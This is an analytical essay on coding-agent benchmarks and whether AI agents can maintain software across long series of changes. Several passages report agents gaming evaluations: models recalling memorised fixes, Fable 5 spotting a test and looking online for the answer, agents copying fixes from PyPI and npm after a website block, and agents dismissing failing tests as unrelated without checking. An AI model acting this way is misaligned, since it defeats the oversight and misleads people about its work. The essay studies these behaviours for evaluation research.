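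The argument from testing is stronger against some parts of the case than others. A large set of tests for earlier behaviour is well suited to catching inherited failures. It helps less with code debt, which by definition passes its tests, although agents may also make code easier to restructure. It also doesn't resolve much of the conceptual objection. Brooker's own examples of things to understand include whether the software makes the user's life easier, which few tests can measure. People would read less code, but someone would still have to choose what to check, which takes the kind of knowledge Mastykarz describes.

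### Maintenance as the deciding question

The web developer Jens Oliver Meiert thinks AI's effect on software development depends on how well it learns to maintain software. In *Whether AI Will Be Catastrophic for Software Development Depends on Maintenance* (2026), Meiert argues that nearly all software decays, so if AI can't maintain it, the volume of generated code may even create more maintenance work for people. If AI can, it may affect almost everything in the profession. Meiert thinks AI will probably learn to do this but can't yet, and wants to leave the question open out of respect for what it takes to keep code going for decades.

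Meiert supports the claim that AI cannot yet handle maintenance by linking to results on FrontierCode, which are only indirect evidence about years of upkeep. But the position as a whole is sensible. Meiert treats the empirical objection as true of today's models but accepts that it may not hold for later ones. Meiert also keeps part of the conceptual objection, because maintenance includes deciding what software should do and what to remove as needs change. Cherny, who leaves large codebases out of his claim, might agree with most of this.

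### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the conceptual dispute is about what to call "coding" and who should be responsible for it. The rest comes down to five questions that evidence can help answer:

1. Is code that passes its tests usually good enough to use, or would the people who maintain the project turn much of it down?
2. Do agents do worse when they build on their own earlier changes than when they start from code that people wrote?
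3. If so, is the main cause unfinished or broken work, which better checks could catch, or badly built code that passes every check?
4. Are new models becoming reliable over long series of changes as quickly as they are becoming capable on single tasks?
5. Do companies and open-source projects that depend on agents run into the trouble that critics predict, such as more regressions, slower changes and engineers who can't repair their own systems?

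## Does passing the tests mean that the work is usable?

An agent's patch can pass all the tests for a SWE-bench task even though the project's maintainers would reject it for solving only part of the problem, breaking something that no test covers, or making the code harder to work with. If that happens often, a high solve rate on isolated tasks overstates how much work agents can take over. OpenAI also found that many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were themselves wrong.

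### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Before it stopped using the benchmark in February 2026, OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a specific implementation that the task description did not mention. One task, for example, is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the human developer happened to write, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and its tests check all three fixes, but the agent receives the report of only one bug.

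To find out what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three had memorized some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted a comment from it word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django.

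Overly strict tests lower a model's score by failing code that works, while remembered answers raise it. These faults don't simply cancel out, because remembering the answer helps most on the tasks with unfair tests. A model that has never seen the human fix is unlikely to name its function `get_annotation`, as the test requires, but one that remembers the fix will pass.

OpenAI found faults in 82 of the benchmark's tasks, or about 16%. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 60 or so of the 82. It may have worked out some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but memory probably explains many of these passes. Progress from 84% to 95% on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that models got better at programming, and a model that scores 70% could be better than its score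 suggests.

OpenAI's audit was unlikely to find tests that are too weak, because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing. Such tests turned up later in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers said the main problem was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks.

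OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a result. It had a commercial reason to do so, since Anthropic's models were far ahead of GPT-5.5 on that benchmark. But it published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can check, and Epoch AI, which does not sell models, now also labels that benchmark "Flawed".

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

Even a sound test checks only part of what a maintainer looks for. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 agent patches as they would ordinary pull requests. METR did not tell them which patches came from people and which from agents.

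The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score. For example, if maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, METR divides 34 by 68 and reports 50%.

After this adjustment, the rate at which maintainers would accept the agent's patches was still about 24 percentage points below its test pass rate (35 points without the adjustment). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

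Maintainers refused some patches because of code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Other patches broke something else or did not properly fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a functional error. The reasons for refusal varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

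METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model would complete successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because nearly all SWE-bench tasks are short.

The size of the gap depends heavily on who reviews the patches. It was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer reviewed everything. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally run on a pull request, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which are already in their projects. But METR told them not to mark a patch down for lacking its own tests, which helped the agents.

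The study's biggest limit is the age of its models. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the results can't show how many patches from the models of December 2026 a maintainer would reject. The study also doesn't establish that the gap between test scores and maintainer acceptance is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference was much smaller, and not statistically significant, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

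### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. More than 20 open-source developers made its 150 tasks from 36 projects that they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The agent gets a short description of the change and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

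For each task, the maintainer writes a list of weighted criteria and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing any one of them would keep the change from being merged. An attempt that fails a blocker scores zero. Any other attempt scores the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

Programs and language models grade each attempt, rather than the maintainers. Ordinary tests check what the code does, and commands run the project's build and style checks. Another program runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes before the repair can't detect the bug. A further check detects changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. Language models judge qualities such as readability, and can adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to find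 a bad solution that passes the checks and a good one that fails them.

One task shows the kind of fault these criteria can catch. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the stream. The output is correct, but if a developer later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the attempt scores zero.

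When FrontierCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Claude Fable 5 soon raised the top score on the hardest 50 to 29.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. Fable 5 scored about 80% on SWE-bench Pro, but the two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the 50-point gap does not measure how much stricter maintainers are than tests.

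Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. Its model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

By the benchmark's own definition, at least 49% of Fable 5.2's attempts were good enough to merge, so its average score does not mean that maintainers would refuse 51% of its changes. An attempt that fails a blocker scores zero, while one that clears every blocker can still lose points for smaller faults. The share of attempts that clear every blocker can therefore be higher than the average score, but not lower.

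Version 2.0 also puts more weight on unstated requirements. If the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent should fix both. OpenAI criticised SWE-bench Verified for tests that checked for things the description left out, but the two cases differ in whether a careful programmer could infer the requirement. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from a request to read type hints, but someone who has just found a bug can reasonably look for copies of it. Many cases will fall in between, and their scores will depend on what the maintainer considers obvious.

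Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Devin and trains its own coding model. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised that model in September with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1. Cognition does not publish the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. Epoch AI lists FrontierCode results but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

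However, there is little sign that Cognition has skewed the benchmark to favour its own product, SWE-2. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell to 23.9%, about half the score of Opus 5.5. Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, lost almost exactly as many points, so the drop doesn't suggest that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 specifically to the older tasks.

### Senior SWE-Bench

The models in METR's study are old, and FrontierCode's headline score does not separate working code from good code. *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) reports two results for newer models on the same tasks. The data company Snorkel AI developed it with researchers from Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It has 100 tasks from 12 projects, and Snorkel AI keeps half of the tasks private.

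The basic solve rate is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes behavioural tests. For new features, an agent follows experts' instructions to write these tests to fit each submitted solution. The tasteful solve rate also requires the code to meet quality standards, such as following the project's usual practices and avoiding needless code. Language models judge some aspects of quality.

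Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, published these results on 7 July:

| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but ranked last when solutions also had to meet a quality standard. Fewer than a third of its working solutions met that standard, compared with more than three-fifths of Fable 5's. A team choosing by solve rate alone would have picked the model whose code needed the most cleanup.

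Three weeks later, though, the same GPT-5.5 model's tasteful solve rate had risen to 29.5%, while Fable 5's had risen only to 34.7%, cutting Fable 5's lead from 13 points to 5. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, explains that Snorkel AI had replaced its single AI judge with a panel of two, run each model three times, tested the leading models at more effort settings and changed which tasks counted. It's unclear which of these changes helped GPT-5.5 so much. The panel probably didn't cause the rise just by grading more leniently, since it lowered scores by about 4% on average. The reversal in the table may therefore be due in good part to how Snorkel AI ran and graded the models in early July.

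The late-July results also show that the best models often solve different tasks. Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%, each solving 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. A team that could run all three and recognise the good solution would do much better than a team using only one.

Fable 5 also had the highest share of tasks solved tastefully on all three tries. That share can't exceed its single-try rate of 34.7%, so the model failed at least one try on 65% or more of the tasks.

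On a later leaderboard from Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a tasteful solve rate of 39.3% and a basic rate of 61.8%, compared with 36.8% and 60% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 already had a basic rate of 62.1% in July, so nearly all of the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 seems to have been in quality. Astra's solutions meet the quality standard about as often as Opus 5.5's, so Astra does not share the weakness of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But more than a third of the working solutions from each of the two leading models fall short of that standard.

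### Agents that copy the fix

Both benchmarks use changes that developers have already made to real projects, so a capable agent with internet access can look for them. In one Senior SWE-Bench task, Fable 5 matched the request to a change in the photo program Immich and checked whether it could get online to see how the developers had made it. Ehrenberg found signs that the model had identified the task as a test in 49% of Fable 5's trials, compared with 16.7% of Opus 4.8's and 2% of GPT-5.5's.

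Snorkel AI responded in July by blocking all websites except a short list that agents need for their work. That list included PyPI, the public store from which programmers download Python packages. A task starts from an old version of a project, and PyPI may carry a newer release that already contains the fix, so an agent can still download that release and copy the changed lines. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* reports that agents consistently copied fixes from newer releases on PyPI and on npm, the equivalent store for JavaScript.

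Snorkel AI excludes trials in which it detects copying. At first it also dropped 12 of the 100 tasks from the score, but it now drops only 5 because the three trials per model usually include at least one without detected copying. Cognition gives zero to runs that consult a source containing the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Any undetected copying would make the models look better than they are.

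If a model finds a published answer during a test, its result doesn't show how it would perform without one. Looking up how somebody else fixed a bug is often sensible for a working programmer, but most requests for changes to a company's own software have no published answer.

### Are the refusals a fair measure?

People who think coding is largely solved can reply that reviewers have different tastes and reject human work too. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches, even though their own projects had once accepted all of them. So a rejection does not prove that a patch is bad, and a 100% acceptance rate is not a realistic target.

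However, differences in taste don't explain most of the gap METR found. The same maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches but only a third to a half of the agent patches that had passed the tests. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met it, so reviewers mostly agreed that these were nearly ready. The agents' scores under this standard were still roughly half their test scores.

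The reply is stronger against FrontierCode. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the model solution differs from the change that the project accepted, and Cognition reports that its checks often found rare cases that the original change handled wrongly. Some of the accepted human changes might therefore fail the benchmark's criteria. Cognition gives no human score to compare with Fable 5.2's 49.1%. The model would be close to the level of experienced contributors if they scored 60% on the same tasks, but far behind if they scored 95%.

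A better objection is that these tests evaluate an agent's first draft. Human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the human patches in METR's study were the versions that projects had accepted. METR makes this point itself and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. For instance, a reviewer could explain the `LOG_WARNING()` fault in one sentence, and an agent could fix it quickly. But METR didn't give the agents a second attempt, so we can't tell from its study how many refusals a round of comments would have prevented.

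Feedback also takes work, because somebody has to find the fault first. If a person does this, agents may well produce changes that maintainers accept, but people still have to read every change.

Another model could review the code instead. Cognition and Snorkel AI already use language models to judge parts of code quality, so models can evidently detect some of these faults when experts have written down what to look for. But in everyday work, nobody spends 40 hours preparing such a list for each change. Without one, an automatic reviewer would have to detect that two lines of a warning bypass the new helper, and that this will matter to whoever changes the helper next.

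## What happens when an agent builds on its own earlier work?

METR's maintainers and the graders of FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench judged each change separately. When each change builds on the last, the agent's chance of completing the whole series also matters.

The chance of completing every step in a row shrinks quickly even if the agent's work never gets worse. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of steps completes ten in a row only about 11% of the time. To show that agents do worse on their own code, a benchmark has to show a larger drop than this, or compare results on the same step when the agent starts from its own code and when it starts from other code.

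Real series depart from the formula for several reasons. Successes cluster because some projects are easier than others. Suppose an agent succeeds at every step in half of its projects and has a 60% chance of success at each step in the rest. It averages 80% per step, but it gets through ten steps in just over half of its projects, while the formula gives 11%. A failure at one step can also make later steps fail. Repairs help the agent if only the finished program counts, since an agent that breaks something at step 3 and fixes it at step 7 has still succeeded.

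### Bigger tasks

Benchmarks of long projects often change three things at once: each task is bigger, the series of tasks is longer, and the agent starts from its own code instead of the developers'. Only the last change tests whether an agent's earlier work makes its later tasks harder.

*SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests the effect of bigger tasks. It gives agents 48 tasks, each of which is to turn one release of a Python project into the next. The agent gets the release notes and the text of any linked pull requests and issues. The developers' own changes edit 611 lines in 21 files on average, compared with about 33 lines in SWE-bench. Every task starts from the developers' code rather than from code the agent wrote earlier.

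GPT-5.2 solved 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 22.9% of these tasks. The agent had no earlier tasks here, so its own earlier code can't explain the drop. The formula above could explain much of it. If a release consisted of five independent changes and the agent had a 72.8% chance of getting each one right, it would complete all five about 20% of the time. Le and colleagues found that larger releases were harder. The tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, while the easiest group averaged fewer than two.

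The exact scores are uncertain. Each task is worth two percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 25% runs from 15% to 39%. Scores also depend heavily on the harness. In Le and colleagues' results table, GLM-4.7 scores 39.6% with the SWE-agent harness and 4.2% with OpenHands. The higher figure conflicts with their statement that the best result is 25%, for GPT-5.4.

### The same tasks from two starting points

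SWE-Milestone, first published as EvoClaw, has agents do the same tasks both ways. Deng and colleagues took a stretch of history from each of seven open-source projects, including the machine-learning library scikit-learn and the search tool ripgrep. Language models, with some human guidance, grouped the commits into 98 milestones, each with one coherent goal. One milestone moves a project to a new version of the library it uses to access its database. The average milestone changes 570 lines in 27 files. The team estimates that, in most of the projects, a milestone would take a developer one to three days.

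In the independent runs, each milestone starts from the developers' code. In the continuous runs, the agent keeps one copy of the code and one session throughout, and a milestone appears on its task list once the agent has submitted the milestones it depends on. The instructions tell the agent to check its work by running existing tests or writing new ones. But a submission is final, and the next milestone follows even if the submission broke something.

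The benchmark gives each milestone a score based on three formulas:

- Recall = fixed / required. "Required" is the number of tests that fail before the milestone and pass in the developers' version, and "fixed" is how many of them the agent gets to pass.
- Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1). "Broken" is the number of tests that should have kept passing but fail in the agent's code.
- Score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

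Deng and colleagues average the scores within each project and then across the seven projects.

On average, a milestone has 17 required tests and 6,218 tests that should keep passing. Suppose an agent fixes 15 of the 17 and breaks 15 of the 6,218. Its recall is 15/17, or 0.88, its precision is 16/31, or 0.52, and its score is 0.65. It would have scored 0.94 if it had broken nothing, so breaking 0.24% of the old tests lowers its score by nearly a third.

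So a precision of 0.52 means that the agent broke about as many tests as it fixed, not that half of the old behaviour stopped working. The average of 17 required tests per milestone is also largely due to scikit-learn, which averages 97. The other projects average between one and eight, so a few broken tests there can outnumber all the tests the agent fixed.

These are some of the results from the continuous runs:

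| Model and harness | Score | Recall | Precision | Milestones fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | 38.0% | 55.2% | 37.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 36.3% | 56.3% | 37.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29.6% | 47.6% | 29.6% | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex | 28.9% | 49.7% | 27.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 32.7% | 25.5% | 13.4% |

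In the independent runs, leading models scored above 80%. The gap between independent and continuous runs was widest on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on the milestones one at a time and 21.1% in a continuous run. No agent fully completed more than 13.4% of milestones, which requires passing every required test and every old test. That figure is a share of milestones, although the lay summary on the conference page for *EvoClaw* gives it as 13% of projects. It isn't comparable with the 80%, which is an average score that gives credit for partial work.

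The formula pⁿ can't explain the fall from 80% to 38%, because Deng and colleagues average the scores across milestones instead of requiring the agent to pass every one. An agent unaffected by its earlier work would therefore score about the same in both kinds of run.

However, the 80% is partly a result of how the team prepared the tasks. Annotators had a strong coding agent try each milestone separately, looked at which tests it failed, and added details that it could not have inferred. After several rounds, leading models scored 80% to 90%. The annotators also ran whole series of milestones to find missing information, so they did not simply tune the tasks to favour independent runs. But we shouldn't take 80% as the typical score of early 2026 models on a task that takes a person a few days.

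Pan and colleagues also compared agents working from developers' code with agents working from their own, and concluded that testing agents on developers' code overstates what they can sustain. They list several more benchmarks in which agents build on their own earlier code. In one of these, SWE-Chain, agents make a series of upgrades to software packages, starting each upgrade from the code that the previous one left.

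### Do regressions really accumulate?

Deng and colleagues also added up recall and precision from one milestone to the next. The total for recall rose in nearly a straight line, especially for the best models, so agents implemented about as much of a late milestone as of an early one. The total for precision flattened out because late milestones added little to it. Deng and Chen, in *EvoClaw*, a blog post about the benchmark, conclude that agents remain fairly good at adding features but that regressions accumulate faster than agents repair them.

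Deng and Chen also fitted the scores with a curve that levels off, and estimate that Opus 4.6 would stop improving at about 45% however long the series went on. This estimate is speculative because the projects have only 9 to 23 milestones each.

Whether agents really break more and more tests depends on how the benchmark treats a test that is still failing from an earlier milestone. The definitions imply that it counts again. The benchmark seems to use the developers' code to determine which tests should keep passing, so a test that the agent broke at milestone 3 and hasn't fixed is still on the list at milestone 4.

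Counting the same broken tests again at every later milestone can lower an agent's score considerably. Suppose an agent fixes 15 of 17 required tests at each of 14 milestones. It breaks 15 old tests at the first milestone, never repairs them and never breaks anything else. If those 15 count every time, the agent scores 0.65 at every milestone. If they counted only once, it would average 0.92. The effect on full completion is even greater, because a single old test that the agent breaks at the second milestone and never repairs can keep every later milestone from counting as complete.

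Counting old failures again is reasonable, since a feature that broke last month is still broken for the people who use it. But flat precision then does not show that agents make more new mistakes as they go, because one bad change early on can keep precision low for the rest of the series. Deng and colleagues' analysis of Opus 4.6 fits this explanation. In later milestones, a growing share of the failures it tracks were inherited or were tests that could no longer run.

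Some of these "regressions" may also be features that never worked. By milestone 5, the developers' code contains the features from earlier milestones, so the tests for those features are expected to keep passing. If the agent left part of milestone 2 unfinished, the tests for that part would fail and be counted as broken. The accumulation that Deng and Chen describe is therefore probably a mixture of behaviour that agents broke and work that they never finished.

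### A loop with test results

In SWE-Milestone, the agent doesn't find out which hidden tests it failed. SWE-CI does provide this information. Its 100 tasks come from 68 Python projects. Each one starts from an old version of the code and aims at a later version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits further on. Chen and colleagues divide the work between two agents, which normally run on the same model:

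1. The benchmark runs the later version's tests on the current code.
2. The first agent, the architect, reads the failures and the code, and writes up to five requirements in plain language.
3. The second agent, the programmer, changes the code to meet them.
4. The benchmark runs the tests again, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting code and c\* the developers' later version. If c passes at least as many tests as c₀, its progress is

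a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀)).

If it passes fewer, its progress is negative:

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀).

The overall score is a weighted average over the N rounds, Σγⁱa(cᵢ) / Σγⁱ, where cᵢ is the code after round i. When γ is 1, all rounds count equally, and a higher γ gives more weight to later ones.

For example, suppose the starting code passes 100 tests and the developers' version passes 120. An agent's code passes 110 tests after the first round, 115 after the second and 90 after the third, so its progress is 0.5, 0.75 and −0.1. With γ = 1 it scores 0.38. With γ = 2 it scores 0.23, because the bad last round counts for more.

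This score depends only on the total number of passing tests, so an agent that fixes ten tests and breaks ten others scores the same as one that changes nothing. The zero-regression rate does reflect the broken tests. Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the projects without a regression, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so on more than half.

Those rates cover whole projects, so an agent that rarely breaks anything in one round can still break something in many projects. If every project took 20 independent rounds, a zero-regression rate of 25% would mean a 93% chance of getting through each round without breaking anything, and a rate of 50% would mean a 97% chance. Stronger models often finish early, so their true rate per round may be lower. For example, a rate of 50% over ten rounds would mean a 93% chance per round.

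SWE-CI provides only weak evidence that agents get worse as a series goes on. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, close to an even split. For 11 models, each regression affected fewer tests over time. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because agents deal with the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. Most of the progress came in the first four rounds.

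SWE-CI also doesn't let either agent run tests. A programmer using Claude Code or Codex would normally let the agent run the project's tests before it finished, which would catch many regressions. The zero-regression rate also counts a project as failed even if the agent fixes the regression in the next round. Both choices make the models look less dependable than they would probably be in normal use.

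### Newer models

The models in SWE-Milestone and SWE-CI date from early 2026 or before. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents in October, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the team works at Tencent, which develops Hunyuan 4 Preview, one of the tested models.

Each of FeatureArc's 73 tasks follows one feature as developers extended it in 2 to 10 stages. In one task, the agent first adds a command that starts a run, then one that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and then support for files as input. A typical stage changes 426 lines of code. The agent keeps the same session and code throughout, and receives each stage's specification only after finishing the previous stage. Hidden tests check every stage, and a final set checks the whole feature, but the agent never sees the results.

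Claude Opus 5.5 passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of features. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 67.1% and 37.0%, and the averages for all ten agents were 62.7% and 28.5%. Snorkel AI reports a similar gap on SlopCodeBench, where GPT-6 Astra solved 31.6% of steps when only each step's own tests counted, but 16.3% when tests from earlier steps also had to pass.

Some of the fall in FeatureArc is expected, because a whole feature needs every stage to work. Agents passed 63% of first stages and, when all earlier stages had passed, 70% of later ones. Multiplying these rates gives 44% for a feature with two stages, which matches the actual completion rate. For five stages it gives 15%, but agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages (two runs). Long features may have harder stages, and the final tests also catch faults that the stage tests miss. A quarter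 of the runs that passed their last stage failed the final tests.

Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time after passing the previous stage, compared with 22.6% after failing it. Hard features could produce a gap like this even if earlier mistakes had no effect, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents working on the same stage of the same feature. The gap was nearly as large, at 72.6% against 29.0%. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, though, and this comparison doesn't correct for that.

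The agents' code provides more direct evidence. Language models examined each failed run, and one of the researchers checked a sample of their judgments. Mistakes from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures at later stages and fully explained 47.1% of them.

By contrast, the length of the series seems to matter little as long as the agent's earlier work is correct. When all earlier stages had passed, agents did about as well from the fourth stage onwards as at the second. Runs with no failures so far tend to involve better agents and easier features, though, which could hide some decline. When a session grows too long for the model, the harness has to replace earlier parts with a summary, which was associated with a drop of only five or six percentage points. Deng and colleagues even found that, in the first half of a series, agents often needed fewer turns than they did for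 the same milestones in isolation, because they already knew the code.

Wang and colleagues found far fewer regressions than Deng and colleagues did. When the finished feature worked, only 3.3% of runs had broken something else in the project. Including runs in which the feature did not work, the figure was 11.1% overall and 20.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Their series are also shorter, averaging 3.6 stages compared with 14 milestones per project in SWE-Milestone. And if SWE-Milestone counts unfinished features as broken in later milestones, some of its regressions are what Wang and colleagues would call inherited defects. Newer models may also break less, but the benchmarks are too different to tell.

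### Wouldn't someone report the bug?

People who think coding is largely solved can object that nobody works like this. If the first version of a feature doesn't work, a user or a colleague will usually say so, and the agent can fix it before building on it. On this view, FeatureArc and SWE-Milestone measure how agents perform when nobody checks their work.

Wang and colleagues distinguish four levels of help that a user can give between stages. The user can explain how to fix a failed stage, point out what is going wrong, say only that the stage failed, or say nothing. FeatureArc tests only the last level. Tencent's earlier internal tests covered the other three, but Wang and colleagues do not compare the levels on the same tasks.

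Their results give the objection some support. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent did not notice the earlier mistake. It noticed the mistake in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. This suggests that current agents could repair many of their errors if somebody pointed them out, although the mistakes that agents notice may be easier to fix.

The agents' own tests were a poor substitute for such a report. About 74% of stages ended with the agent's tests passing, but only 53% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, only slightly more than the 50% for all stages. An agent that misreads a requirement will often write a test that repeats the mistake. When an agent's last test failed, the agent dismissed the failure in 321 of 367 cases as unrelated to its work or already there before it started. It had checked by running the same test on the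 code it started from in only 23 of those 321 cases.

Not all of these failures are clear-cut mistakes. One of the researchers looked at 60 cases in which the agent had tested every requirement and still failed. In 46 of them, the specifications stated or implied what the hidden test expected. In the other 14, the agent could have learned this only from the existing code. A user might have answered a question about such a detail in a few seconds, but the agent can't ask questions in this benchmark.

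SWE-CI is some evidence on the other side. Its architect sees the test failures after every round, for up to 20 rounds, yet most models met all the requirements in fewer than half of the tasks. This feedback is in one respect better than most teams get, because the architect learns of every failing test at once, while users report only the problems they run into, perhaps weeks later, when other code already depends on the faulty part.

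But we can't conclude from SWE-CI that feedback doesn't help much. It tested older models, and the programmer sees only the architect's account of at most five problems, not the failure reports themselves. Of the three benchmarks in which agents build on their own code, SWE-CI is also both the only one that gives feedback and the only one that forbids agents to run tests. A fair comparison would put the same agents through the same series at each of the four levels of help.

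The objection is probably strongest for regressions that existing tests can detect. Many teams run all their tests automatically on each proposed change and refuse to merge it if any fail. SWE-Milestone has no such requirement, so an agent can break 15 old tests and move on to the next milestone. If it had to fix the regressions first, they could not lower its later scores. Automatic tests help less when new behaviour is wrong from the start, because the only tests for it may be ones the agent has just written. Somebody else then has to notice the problem, and many of the failures in FeatureArc are of this kind.

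People already do some of this checking. Wang and colleagues studied 8,728 coding sessions at Tencent and found that the user sent a further message in 43.5% of them. The first such message added a constraint in 30% of cases and clarified a requirement in 20%. For a team that works this way, tests without feedback probably overstate how often mistakes will pile up. But they are a fair test of the bigger claim that agents can maintain software without anyone checking their work, and Opus 5.5 failed to complete half of the features without feedback.

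## Do the losses come from unfinished work or from badly built code?

When agents do worse on their own code, the cause may be inherited failures (earlier tests that the code already fails) or code debt (code that passes its tests but is harder to build on). The two most relevant studies seem to disagree about which matters more. In SlopCodeBench, the structure of agents' code gets worse as they extend it. In SWE-Maintain, when agents' own code passes the earlier tests, they do about as well on it as on the developers' code.

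### Structure gets worse as agents extend a program

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems for SlopCodeBench, including the code search tool described earlier, and divided them into 196 steps. The agent starts from an empty folder and extends its own program with each new specification. The specification describes the program's required inputs and outputs but leaves its internal design to the agent, and the agent cannot see the tests. The 15 models in the study range from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.5, so none is newer than the spring of 2026.

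The benchmark has two measures of structure. The first, erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. That number equals one plus the number of points where the code can branch, such as an `if` or a loop. The second, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once.

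- Mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)
- Erosion = mass of the functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions
- Verbosity = wasteful or duplicated lines / all lines

Suppose a program has three functions. Two are simple, with complexities of 4 and 3 and lengths of 16 and 9 lines, so their masses are 4 × 4 = 16 and 3 × 3 = 9. The third has 25 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × 5 = 60. Erosion is 60/85, or 0.71. If the agent implements a new feature by adding four branches and 11 lines to the third function, its mass rises to 16 × 6 = 96 and erosion rises to 96/121, or 0.79.

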